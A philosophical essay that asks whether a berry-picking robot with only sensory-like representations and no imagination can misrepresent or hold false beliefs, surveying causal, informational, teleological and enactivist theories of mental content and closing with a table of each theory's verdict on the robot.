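# Can a system with only sensory-like representations, and no imagined scenarios, hold false beliefs?

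## The question and the argument behind it

A belief is false when the world is not as the believer takes it to be. Philosophers of mind disagree about how much a system needs to hold a false belief. One old view holds that sensation alone is never enough, because a patch of colour or a twinge just occurs, and error arises only later, when a mind judges that something is so or represents something that is not there. If that view is right, a system with only sensory-like states that never imagines anything could hold no false beliefs, and perhaps no beliefs at all.

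Suppose a berry-picking robot has a camera that delivers a grid of colour and brightness values. Its memory holds grids of the same kind, recorded from real berries, and a comparison routine scores each incoming grid against them. When the score passes a threshold, the arm reaches for the matching spot and the gripper closes. The robot never generates a grid of its own, so it does not fill in the hidden side of a berry, predict the next frame or run through what would happen if it reached further left. Then someone leaves a red-painted stone about the size of a berry on the bush. The score passes the threshold and the arm reaches for the stone.

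Does the robot falsely believe that the stone is a berry, or has it only malfunctioned? Even "malfunctioned" is only loosely accurate, because the camera, the comparison and the arm all worked as designed, although the robot picked the wrong object.

In some cases of this kind, there is good reason to speak of false belief. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe Alice, a student who waits at a stop for a bus whose service ended the day before. Waiting will not get her to the university, so either she is bad at choosing means to her ends or she is mistaken about her situation. Anyone who grants that she is rational has to conclude that she is mistaken. The same reasoning covers a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away, so the argument does not depend on language. It is less clear whether the argument applies to the robot,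 because it assumes that the agent is instrumentally rational, meaning that it selects means suited to its goals, and a critic can refuse to grant that to a matching routine. Bielecka and Miłkowski also allow that simple tracking, such as a cell's movement along a chemical gradient, can succeed or fail without any representation.

### Terms

A *representation* is a state of a system that stands for something and that the system can use in place of that thing to guide its behavior. The rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age, but they are not a representation in this sense because, as Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation*, nothing in the tree uses them. In the robot, the comparison routine uses the camera grid, and the arm acts on the result.

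The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content, here the grid of values. The *content* is what the representation represents to be the case. The *target* is the thing the system is using the representation to represent on a given occasion, whatever the content. When the robot reaches, the target is the stone, but the content is open to dispute. If the content is "berry here", it does not match the target, and the robot *misrepresents* the stone. If it is only "red and round here", the robot represents the stone correctly, and its reach fails only through bad luck.

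A *truth condition* is how the world must be for a content to be true, and the world either meets it or does not. An *accuracy condition* is how the world must be for a representation to be accurate, and the world can meet it to a degree. A portrait that makes the nose slightly too long is slightly inaccurate, but not false. Victor Caston's *Why Aristotle Needs Imagination*, a study of how Aristotle accounts for error, uses "error" broadly enough to include this kind of inaccuracy, and "misrepresentation" needs to be understood just as broadly.

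A *judgment* is the act of taking something to be true, and a *belief* is the standing state of taking it to be true, which guides inference and action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is false when the world doesn't match it, whereas a desire is merely unsatisfied. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), beliefs are commonly unified by their role in producing action, since someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. The robot meets this condition because it acts as if the stone were a berry. Other accounts require more. Myers's *Imaginative Beliefs* also lists responsiveness to evidence and availability for many different inferences, and holds that a state cut off from the rest of a subject's reasoning is not a belief. The robot's match score drives only one arm movement.

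Fred Dretske, who analysed representation in terms of biological function, similarly held that simpler systems can have representations without full-fledged beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) recounts his example of marine bacteria with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-poor water lies, so for Dretske they represent its location. But he held that the bacteria have no full-fledged beliefs, because beliefs require many such systems, integrated with one another and acquired partly through associative learning. He regarded the questions of how many systems are needed, and how well integrated they must be, as terminological.

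### Format and decoupling

A system with only sensory-like representations and no imagined scenarios lacks two separate things, a sentence-like *format* and *decoupling*. A representation's format is the way it encodes its content. Sensory-like representations encode content by position, intensity or quality, as perception does, while sentence-like ones combine words or symbols. Decoupling is the ability to hold a representation apart from the system's record of how things actually are.

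Myers distinguishes two things that people ordinarily call "imagination". *Imagistic imagining* is any thinking in an image-like format, and *attitude imagining* is entertaining a content without taking a stand on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) illustrates the attitude with an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, in which children join a pretend tea party with empty cups. When the experimenter tips one cup over, the children treat it as empty and the other cup as full. A child in such a game draws conclusions that hold only within the pretence, and so does not expect the spilled "tea" to make the table wet.

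Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of state.

| | The system treats the content as actual | The system holds the content apart from what it treats as actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensory-like format** | The berry robot's camera grid, which goes straight to the arm | Picturing a horse galloping through the kitchen |
| **Sentence-like format** | Having read, and remembering, that garden snails are hermaphrodites | Supposing, for the sake of a proof, that there is a largest prime number |

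The berry robot has only states of the upper-left kind. A person can have such states without looking at anything. Myers's example is imagining what the inside of one's fridge currently looks like. This is *mental imagery*, a perception-like representation without a matching stimulus, but the person uses it as information about the actual fridge, so imagery alone does not amount to decoupling.

Decoupling does not need imagery either. A person can suppose that there is a largest prime without picturing anything. Kendall Walton holds more generally that imagining can occur without imagery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the contemporary tendency. Amy Kind disagrees, arguing that an account based on images better explains what imagination is directed at, why it is active and what it feels like. Her argument may not apply to supposing, since philosophers dispute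 whether supposing is a kind of imagining.

The row a state belongs in depends on its vehicle, and introspection is a poor guide to the vehicle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* describes a box that displays a picture of a rabbit on its surface. The picture might come from a slide projector inside the box or from a computer processing strings of 0s and 1s. Similarly, when someone "sees" a rabbit in the mind's eye, the experience is image-like, but the brain states behind it might be picture-like or sentence-like.

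### The argument

The case against false beliefs in the berry robot has three premises.

(1) A false belief needs a vehicle that can misrepresent.

(2) A sensory-like pattern cannot misrepresent.

(3) Only a representation of what is not actual makes falsity possible.

The conclusion is that a system with only sensory-like patterns and no imagined scenarios has no false beliefs.

Premises (1) and (2) are enough to conclude that the system cannot hold false beliefs, whether or not it can imagine scenarios. All its vehicles are sensory-like patterns. By (2), none of them can misrepresent, so by (1), none of them can carry a false belief. Premise (3) supports the same conclusion without relying on the format of the representations. Falsity requires a representation of what is not actual, and the system never has one, so nothing in it is false.

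Premises (2) and (3) rule out false beliefs in different systems, so refuting one leaves the other in place. Premise (2) does not apply to a robot that stores sentences such as "berry at A4" and acts on them but never supposes anything. Under premise (3), it still cannot hold false beliefs, even when the thing at A4 is a stone. A robot that rehearses its reaches in picture-like simulations meets the requirement in (3), but (2) still rules out false beliefs for it.

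Premise (3) is trivially true if it means only that a false representation represents something that is not actual. If the robot's state falsely has the content "berry here", there is no such berry. This follows from the meaning of "false" and gives no reason to require imagination. To exclude the berry robot, (3) has to mean that a system can be wrong only if it can represent situations *without taking them to be actual*. That is a substantive claim about what the system can do, and it needs a separate argument.

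Premise (2) rests on one or more of three reasons, which are easy to run together.

*A sensory-like pattern merely registers its cause.* Martínez illustrates the consequence with a toy theory that nobody has ever endorsed, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red bulb cause the same state, that state means "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", and it is correct both times. The robot's grid would likewise mean "berry or painted stone". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and usually treat it as an objection to such theories.

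*The format has no truth conditions.* A grid of brightness values has no part that picks out a subject or ascribes a property to it, so on this view it cannot be true or false, just as a photograph cannot. But this reason does not fully establish (2), because a grid without truth conditions can still have accuracy conditions, as a portrait does, and it misrepresents if it is inaccurate. A defender who relies on format would have to strengthen (1) to say that a false belief needs a vehicle with *truth* conditions.

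One argument is that merely having a sensory-like representation does not commit a system to anything being the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes several versions of this idea. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, divided experience into a raw feel and a judgment, and held that either could occur without the other. Only the judgment can be right or wrong. Early adverbialists held that a person who sees a tomato is "appeared to" redly and roundly. This describes the person's state and does not present an object that could fail to match. Charles Travis, a contemporary philosopher, holds that seeing makes us aware of part of our environment and that error starts with what we take it to be. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at the dinner table, you may take them to be having an affair. If they aren't, what you took to be the case is false,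 but your seeing is neither true nor false.

The fact that the robot's grid misled the arm does not show that the grid was inaccurate. A car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, and the car is not inaccurate. Stronger evidence against (2) comes from how people judge experiences. When a red fish looks blue, many would call the experience itself inaccurate, whatever the viewer goes on to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that experiences have accuracy conditions dominates the recent literature, so (2) is a minority position about human perception. But much of the case for the majority view rests on intuitions about conscious experience, and it is doubtful how far these extend to a camera grid.

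### Infallible, or without beliefs

A being can lack false beliefs either because all its beliefs are true or because, like a pebble, it has no beliefs. The argument that the berry robot cannot be in error could lead to either conclusion, but most of its defenders have reason to accept the second. If a pattern has no truth condition, or doesn't commit the robot to a claim about the world, it can be neither true nor false. Any such reason for denying that the robot has a false belief about the stone is also a reason for denying that it has the true beliefs it seemed to have about berries.

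The robot can be infallible only if a pattern registers whatever causes it. On that view, the robot would be right about the berry, the stone, a red glove and a smear on the lens, so "right" would no longer separate its good reaches from its bad ones. Martínez lists room for misrepresentation among the widely agreed constraints on theories of representation, so an infallible robot suggests that the theory has gone wrong.

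Anyone who denies that the robot has beliefs must also explain why it picks berries successfully most of the time. According to Bielecka and Miłkowski, when an agent acts on a representation, the representation's accuracy helps to explain why the action works, and its inaccuracy can explain why the action fails. A defender of the argument can instead explain the robot's success by a reliable causal link between berries and reaches, which requires no belief. Or the defender can follow Dretske and say that the robot has representations but no beliefs, unless they have used (2) to deny that its patterns represent anything.

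### Being wrong and finding out

A system might be wrong and have no way to discover it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, illustrated this with a frog that snaps at both flies and small metal pellets. He contrasted it with Macbeth, who sometimes starts at the mere appearance of a dagger but, unlike the frog, can recover from the mistake. Mark Bickhard went further and required any naturalistic theory of representation to account for the detection of error. In *I err therefore I think* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2019), Krystyna Bielecka makes the related complaint that Fodor, Dretske and Ruth Millikan all allow for error, but none of them explains how the system itself could detect it.

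The berry robot, as described so far, drops the stone into its basket and moves on. A second version has a pressure sensor in its gripper that makes it release anything too hard and lowers the weight of the stored pattern behind that reach. This robot improves with practice, but it is less certain that it detects *errors*. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that a control system can revise its model through negative feedback without any sensitivity to what the model represents. They look for that sensitivity in systems that check a model's consistency with several sources of feedback. The sensor also plays no part in the first reach for the stone, before the gripper closes, so if that reach expressed a mistake in one robot, it did in both.

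Donald Davidson held that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he gave little explicit support for this view. It adds that many developmental psychologists think children do not recognise that beliefs can be false until they are at least three, so his view would imply that two-year-olds believe nothing, which is hard to accept.

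Premise (3) may owe some of its appeal to the same connection. To discover that the stone was not a berry, a system plausibly has to retain the content "berry here" while no longer taking it to be true, and that is a decoupled representation. This makes (3) quite plausible as a claim about *discovering* error, but the argument depends on it as a claim about *being* in error. If Fodor's frog is wrong about the pellet, it is wrong even though it lacks the capacity for decoupled representation.

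## What a state needs in order to misrepresent

Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet, or the robot about the stone, depends on what their inner states mean. Premise (2) rested partly on the idea that a sensory-like pattern merely registers its cause, so it is right about whatever sets it off. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain how a state could get its meaning from its causes or its biological role and still sometimes be wrong. Many of their examples are simple systems such as frogs, bacteria and fuel gauges, so the theories are easy to apply to the berry robot.

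The state that matters is the one that makes the arm reach out. A patch of the camera grid is a *match* when it scores above the threshold. A match is a sensory-like pattern because it consists of colour and brightness values arranged by position.

### Signs that cannot be false

Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, and a child's red spots may mean measles. Philosophers call this *natural meaning*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that it is never false. If smoke means fire, there is a fire. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be false, but if something other than measles caused her spots, they never meant measles. Similarly, a tree may not grow a new ring in a very bad season, so someone who counts eleven rings may get the age of a twelve-year-old tree wrong, but that is the person's mistake and not a false meaning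 in the rings.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave an exact version of this idea. A signal carries the information that something is so if the signal and what the receiver already knows together make its probability 1, and what the receiver knows would not do so alone. Dretske gave three reasons for not accepting a probability below 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 91 per cent probable that a thing is red, and 91 per cent probable that it is round, would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the thing is red *and* round, because the probability of both together can be below 90 per cent. Second, information could be lost along a chain even if no single link lost any. If C makes B 91 per cent probable, and B makes A 91 per cent probable, C can still make A less than 90 per cent probable. Third,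 Dretske saw no way to choose a lower threshold that would keep information closely tied to knowledge without being arbitrary. If you draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, so it would be odd to say you have that information. On this definition, there is no false information.

Suppose that 94 of every 100 matches on a farm come from berries and 6 come from painted stones. A match then does not carry the information that a berry is there. At most, it carries the information that something red, round and berry-sized is facing the camera, and only while the camera works properly. Premise (2) would be true if the content of a match were just the information it carries, but Dretske did not equate belief with information. For him, a belief belongs to a type of state that has acquired, through learning, the role of carrying certain information,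 and a false belief is an instance that fails to carry it.

### The disjunction problem

The *crude causal theory*, as philosophers call it, is a toy theory that says a state means whatever causes it. A five-step argument shows that, if this theory were true, the robot could not misrepresent anything.

1. A match means whatever causes matches.
2. Suppose that a match means "berry", so the robot is mistaken about the stone.
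3. The stone caused a match.
4. By step 1, a match therefore means "berry or painted stone".
5. The stone is a berry or a painted stone, so the match is correct, which contradicts step 2.

An image altered to fool the comparison routine would widen the state's meaning again, to include that image. Robert Cummins observes in *Covariance II* that any reason the theory gives for calling a case an error is a better reason to think we misdescribed the content.

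Cummins has two replies to the proposal that only *reliable* causes count. Any cause becomes reliable if we describe its circumstances in enough detail, and some mistakes are systematic, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. Both replies apply to the robot, because its routine is fixed and the same stone in the same light will produce a match every time.

Counting only causes that operate under good conditions doesn't help either, because the stone would fool the robot even in perfect light. Even if it didn't, we would still need a reason to say that the state means "dog" rather than "dog in good light", or that it keeps the same meaning in poor light, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

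A second difficulty, the *distality problem*, is to say which stage of the causal chain the match represents. The berry reflects light, the light produces a pattern of charge on the camera's sensor, and that pattern produces the match. If the match means "light of this pattern", the robot is again correct when the stone produces the match. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory has to solve both problems together, which they call "the hard problem".

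Some philosophers don't think error is hard to allow for. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, by Sober, Shapiro and Roche, considers a theory on which a belief has a certain content precisely when it is positively correlated with that content. This theory allows misrepresentation because a correlation can have exceptions. Matches make berries more likely, and the stone is an exception. But matches also make "berry or painted stone" more likely, and the stone fits that correlation. Some further fact therefore has to determine which content the match has. Sober and colleagues look for it in the circumstances in which natural selection would favour the narrower content.

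### Several routes and learning

Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) adds the idea of a function. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. If someone fills the tank with water, the gauge still has this function but fails to perform it, so it misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. In general, a state means what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it.

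People gave the gauge its function, but Dretske wanted an example of a function that nobody had assigned. He used marine bacteria whose internal magnets steer them down to oxygen-poor water. If someone moves a bacterium from the Southern Hemisphere to the North Atlantic, its magnets lead it up into surface water, which is toxic to it. This is a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-poor water is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they are working properly. Cummins calls these the liberal and conservative readings. The same choice arises for the robot, because a match could have the function of indicating berries or just red, round patches.

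To rule out the conservative reading, Dretske first requires that the system have several ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose the bacterium also has a temperature sensor, and either the magnets or the sensor can change a further state that controls where it swims. That state indicates the direction of oxygen-poor water. It doesn't reliably indicate the magnetic field or the temperature, because a change in either can produce it.

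A critic can reply that the state indicates "magnetic change *or* temperature change". Dretske therefore also requires that the creature be capable of learning. If it can always learn to use new cues, there is no fixed list of cues for the state to indicate, and only what the cues are signs of stays constant.

In *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, Richardson (1996) illustrates how learning can give a state its function. As a kitten, his cat Zoey found food whenever she heard it being poured and checked her dish. The internal state that registered the sound came to control her run to the dish, and so acquired the function of indicating that sound. The state misrepresents if the sound of pouring marbles later sets it off.

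The berry robot has only one route to berries and learns nothing, so on this account nothing determines whether it is wrong about the stone. The version with a pressure sensor learns a little, but hardness never triggers a reach, so the sensor is not a second route. Engineers could add a smell sensor that can also trigger a reach, and a routine that lets any new cue do so once it has regularly come just before a successful pick. The robot might then learn to use the hum of wasps. All these cues can be patterns of position, intensity or quality, so the robot could meet Dretske's requirements with sensory-like patterns alone, without imagining anything.

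It is less clear whether the requirements are enough. Multiple routes help to separate the berry from the light it reflects, but not from a good imitation. Cummins objects that Dretske gives us no way to tell whether a state has the function of indicating mice or mice and shrews, except by asking what it would covary with under ideal conditions, so the notion of function adds nothing. A similar objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Fodor, concerns training. If someone had hung a painted stone on the bush while the engineers were recording the robot's berry grids, it would have looked just like a berry to the robot. Replying that the engineers *meant* to record berries explains the robot's meaning by appeal to theirs.

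The learning requirement also has problems. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list of cues is closed after all, although Dretske might appeal to cues that the creature could have learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the requirement also excludes innate perceptual systems. In 1988 Dretske dropped the requirement except for the kind of content that explains behaviour. According to Stich, Dretske counted a representation that helps to shape behaviour as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) concludes that his analysis fits the known mechanisms of conditioning well but misses necessary features of human representation. A robot that met Dretske's conditions might therefore misrepresent without having beliefs in the sense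 that people do.

### Converging channels

Dan Lloyd also relied on several input channels, but he did without learning. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, sets out three conditions that Lloyd took to be sufficient for representation:

- The state depends on at least two input events occurring together.
- Those inputs all depend on some single outside event. If several events qualify, the state represents the one that is most probable given the state.
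- The state can cause behaviour or a further representation.

Lloyd's example is an imaginary device called Squint, which has to move towards light to survive. It has two light sensors whose fields overlap in one region, and its motor runs only when both fire. Each sensor sometimes fires in the dark, but if each did so independently one time in a hundred, both would do so together only one time in ten thousand. The state in which both sensors fire therefore represents a light in the overlap. When both misfire, or two separate lights set them off, that state represents a light that isn't there.

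A berry robot with two cameras and an arm that moves only when both produce a match would be much like Squint. It has only sensory-like patterns, and it would misrepresent if both cameras developed a fault at once. It is harder to tell whether it misrepresents the painted stone. Given a match, "a berry is there" may be very probable, but "something red and round is there" is at least as probable, because every ripe berry is red and round. Lloyd excludes "berry or painted stone" by allowing only *natural* events as contents, not artificial combinations of them. But if "something red and round is there" counts as a natural event, the robot is right about the stone.

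Aizawa objects that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and assign counterintuitive contents. One possible reason, which the robot illustrates, is that Lloyd's theory assigns a definite content only after someone has decided which events are natural. That decision makes the choice between "berry" and "red and round", which the theory was supposed to make.

### Dependence between causes

Fodor tried to do without functions, learning and multiple channels. His proposal starts from the thought that some causes of a state depend on others. A fox at dusk triggers someone's "dog" state only because dogs trigger it and the fox looks like a dog, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes never did. On his *asymmetric dependence theory*, a state means X if three conditions hold:

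- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
- The dependence holds at the time in question, whatever the history behind it.

This seems to give the right result for the robot. If engineers refine the comparison routine so that it can tell a stone's gloss from a berry's, stones stop producing matches but berries still produce them. If they delete the stored berry grids, neither produces matches. So the link between stones and matches depends on the link between berries and matches, and a match means "berry".

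Cummins objects that this result depends on how we imagine breaking each link. Deleting the stored grids would stop berries from producing matches, but so would a blight that turned the berries grey, and stones would then still produce matches. To get the content "berry", we have to imagine breaking the link from berries by changing the robot, and the link from stones by changing how stones look. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against doing so, but he doubts that such a contrived condition could explain *why* a state means what it does.

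Cummins also gives a case in which the dependence is mutual. In one tribe, children learn to catch mice for a potion by practising on shrews, because mice are so rare that perhaps no one has seen one in generations. One learner, Broomhilda, has an internal state that responds to shrews only because it is connected with mice, but it would respond to mice only because she practised on shrews. Cummins argues that the state still means "mouse", since she knows that only mice work in the potion. Fodor would reply that only her current dispositions matter, but Cummins finds this ad hoc.

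Another objection is more damaging in the case of the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which dogs trigger a person's "dog" state through only one visual appearance. The state would then mean the appearance, because dogs would stop triggering it if the appearance did, but the appearance would still trigger it if dogs came to look different. The encyclopedia calls the assumption of a single appearance unrealistic for people, who can recognise a dog in many ways, but it is nearly true of a robot with one camera and one kind of match. By Fodor's conditions, a match would then mean something like "red, round look", and the robot would be right about the stone.

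The theory may not give even this answer. A technician could write the values for a match straight into the robot's memory, and that cause doesn't depend on berries or how they look. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection with the example of microelectrodes in the brain. If such causes count, the second condition is almost never met, for robots or for people.

### Biological function

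According to other theories, called *teleological theories*, a state's content depends on functions, usually understood as what past selection favoured. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping helped earlier hearts to be passed on, and a heart that can't pump still has that function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both use this idea, but they disagree about what the frog's state represents.

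Millikan starts with the *consumer* of the representation, the system that uses it. She asks what had to be true of the world for the consumer's past use of such states to help preserve systems of its type. In the frog, the consumer is the prey-catching system. It fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "food there". When the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is false. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies similar reasoning to monkeys that run into trees on hearing a leopard alarm. The alarm's truth condition is the circumstance in which running into trees would help the monkeys survive.

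Neander starts with the system that *produces* the state and asks what it was selected to respond to. A frog's eye and brain respond to small, dark, moving things. They are not sensitive to nutrition, so they can't have been selected for responding to it. The state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet. The system also responds to the light that reaches the eye, but Neander adds that it does so as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

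Neander's frog can still misrepresent, as when something large and looming triggers the state, or when brain damage makes the frog snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. A match that means "red and round" could likewise be false if, for example, a faulty sensor produced it with nothing red in view. So even if the robot is right about the stone, it doesn't follow that its patterns cannot be wrong.

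Whether the robot has the right kind of function is a further question. A new robot has no ancestors and has never picked a berry, so its parts have only the functions that engineers gave them. A theory meant to explain where meaning comes from can't rely on the engineers' intentions. The robot's matches can still be wrong, as a fuel gauge's reading can, but their meaning comes from the engineers.

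The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the relevant selection must not depend on anyone's intentions but need not be evolutionary. Papineau and Dretske appeal to learning, and Justin Garson argues that it is enough for some items to persist over others because of their effects. The robot with the pressure sensor may qualify, because after a season of picking, some of its stored patterns have kept their weight because they led the gripper to soft things, while others have lost weight because they led it to hard ones.

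If this counts as selection, Millikan's theory makes a match mean something like "soft thing there", because softness explains why the pattern kept its weight. The meaning isn't quite "berry", since a red sponge would pass the same test. The stone is hard, so the match is false, even before the gripper closes, because its meaning comes from earlier picks. A new robot with no earlier picks could make exactly the same movement without being wrong. Supporters of teleological theories generally accept such results, and agree that two physically identical creatures can have states with different meanings.

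A standard objection to Millikan's theory is that it seems to make contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from a fly that carries a disease, or from one it catches while a crow is nearby, so perhaps the frog's state should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski also imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They like the sensation, so they climb a hill each morning to see red things, and so happen to avoid predators called snorf in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf and not red, even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence and replies that a state need not represent the property that causes it, since an animal can represent food even though it can't see that something is nutritious.

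Neander's theory gives the kimu's state the more natural content "red", but it is harder to extend beyond perception because it ties content to causes, and tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is no objection to her theory, since she offers it only as an account of perception. It would be an objection to using the theory for every belief. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts Neander's causal version with one on which a state has the function of *covarying* with what it represents. The two versions can assign different contents, so even theorists who agree that content depends on informational functions may disagree about what the robot's states represent.

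### Content and target

Cummins drew the distinction between content and target in his later work, and it helps explain what goes wrong in the crude causal theory. If whatever a system applied a representation to automatically became part of the representation's content, the content and the target would always match.

The berry robot can misrepresent a stone as a berry. It does so if a stored grid has the content "berry", perhaps because the engineers recorded it from a berry, and the comparison routine applies that grid to the stone. The robot can make this error without considering a berry that it does not take to be there.

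But the distinction between target and content leaves open what the content is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question of what fixes a representation's target as separate from the question of what fixes its content. Cummins appears to have held that functions fix the target, while content depends on how the representation's structure corresponds to the structure of what it represents. On that view, a stored grid might correspond to the stone as well as it does to a berry, at least in colour and outline. The robot would then be wrong only where the grid fails to fit, and where it fails to fit depends on what makes a picture-like state accurate.

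### Being wrong every time

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that tracking theories leave too little room for error. She defines these as theories that identify representation with some causal or correlational link to things in the environment, and includes Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's. Such theories may allow for an occasional mistake, like taking an overweight horse in the distance for a cow. But she thinks they can't allow a representation to be wrong in the same way nearly every time.

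Colour might be an example. If objects don't have the colours we see them as having, then our experiences of red attribute to tomatoes a property they lack whenever we look at one. Mendelovici calls this *reliable misrepresentation* and compares it to a test that gives a person much the same score each time but doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

Mendelovici argues that every tracking theory picks out some conditions that give a representation its content, such as those in which it helps its owner to survive. The representation can't be wrong in those conditions, because whatever it tracks there becomes its content. But a reliable mistake could be useful in those same conditions. If you always misrepresent your car as red, you can still find it in the car park by looking for red. A tracking theory implies that the experience correctly represents whatever it tracks in such cases.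 Mendelovici objects that a theory of representation shouldn't rule out in advance that colour experience is mistaken, though she doesn't claim to show that it is.

Tracking theories may allow the robot to be wrong about a stone, but not about all the berries that it has successfully picked. If Mendelovici is right, this is a fault in the theories, but it does not support premise (2), which rules out any error in sensory-like patterns. It is also unclear how far her argument extends beyond conscious experience. Someone who thinks that experiences of red represent a property that nothing has may appeal to what those experiences are like, but it is hard to see what could give the robot's match a content that it has never tracked.

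### The case that simple minds are never wrong

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the assumption that a frog's state has content for these theories to explain. Their view, *radical enactivism*, holds that what they call a basic mind can be directed at an object, but nothing it does is true or false, or even accurate or inaccurate. Roelofs (2018), in *Why Imagining Requires Content*, describes basic minds roughly as minds without a full human language, or more broadly as minds outside the social practices of telling the truth. They include the minds of all nonhuman animals. If someone moves a dog's food and the dog looks in the old place, the dog fails because its activity doesn't fit its surroundings. In Roelofs's summary, basic minds "can go wrong but cannot get it wrong". Hutto and Myin think that much of adult human perception and action also lacks content.

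The problems with the theories above make a good case for radical enactivism. Correlation is not enough for content, since smoke correlates with fire but isn't right or wrong about it. A state with a function can fail to perform it, but a heart that stops pumping has also failed, and it isn't *false*. The frog may have failed in the same way. It snapped because small, dark, moving things used to be food, and it stayed hungry because this one was a pellet. It isn't obvious that a false representation adds anything to this explanation. Radical enactivism can also explain why Millikan and Neander can't agree on what the frog's state means, since neither of them is right if the state has no content.

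Philosophers disagree about how serious the disjunction problem is. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, reports that three philosophers connected to Rutgers University said in conversation that it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved it. The post nevertheless holds that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, another post on the blog, objects that Hutto and Myin's dispute with their opponents becomes merely verbal, because if they reserve the word "representation" for states with the kind of meaning that language has, cognitive scientists can keep using the states that Dretske and Millikan describe and call them "schmepresentations".

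A more substantive objection comes from imagination. People can judge whether two shapes are the same by picturing one of them rotating, apparently without needing language. Lucia Foglia and Rick Grush argue that the best explanation involves a mental image that is a model of the shape, and that a model is a representation. Hutto and Myin grant that there may be a model but deny that it needs content. A person can stand in for someone else at an event, and even resemble them, without making any claim about them. Similarly, they say, a model can work because it corresponds to the shape, without the imaginer taking it to correspond.

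Roelofs replies that this covers only the *use* of a model, not how someone builds and maintains it. A person who pictures a rotating shape could let the image shrink or change into a different shape. To avoid this, something has to check the image against the shape and adjust it when the two diverge. The shape sets a standard and the adjustments are corrections, so the image has conditions under which it is correct. In the same way, if an attendant kept correcting the stand-in's impression of the absent person at the event, the impression could clearly be inaccurate. Content also explains why the correspondence holds and why the system corrects some differences and ignores others, which correspondence alone doesn't explain.

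Hutto and Myin could object that the imaginer still doesn't *take* the model to correspond to anything. Roelofs thinks this confuses two claims. His opponents would be right if he were claiming that people represent their own models as accurate, but his claim is that people represent *shapes* using models. This reply is convincing but limited. A radical enactivist could still say that the adjustments keep two things aligned, as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature aligned with its setting, and deny that this makes either of them correct.

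Of these arguments, Roelofs's has the conclusion closest to premise (3). He suggests that if only some cognition involves content, imagining does and perception might not, in which case the berry robot would have no content. But his argument depends on correcting a model against an object, and imagining is just his example of where this happens. A robot that adjusted its stored grids to fit the berries in front of it might do the same without imagining anything, if its adjustments count as corrections of error.

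### Verdicts on the robot

The theories disagree about the stone, but none of them requires imagined scenarios for misrepresentation. Most require a function, a history of learning or selection, or several input channels, and a system with only sensory-like patterns can have all of these. The simplest berry robot lacks some of them, so several theories imply that its states have no meaning of their own and therefore can't misrepresent anything. But the robot could acquire the missing features without acquiring an imagination. Premise (2) is true on the crude causal theory, which makes all error impossible. It is also true of the robot on radical enactivism, but because the robot lacks language and the practices that go with it, rather than imagination.

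| Theory | What misrepresentation requires | Verdict on the berry robot |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Impossible, since a state means whatever causes it | Right about the stone, and about anything else that triggers a match |
| Dretske, "Misrepresentation" | A function of indicating something, several routes to it and the ability to learn new ones | No definite error as built; could be wrong with more senses and more learning |
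| Lloyd | At least two channels that converge on one event, and an effect on behaviour or on another representation | With two cameras, wrong if both misfire; right about the stone if "something red and round is there" is a natural event |
| Fodor | One causal law on which all the state's other causes depend | Probably right about the stone, because a match means the look of a berry |
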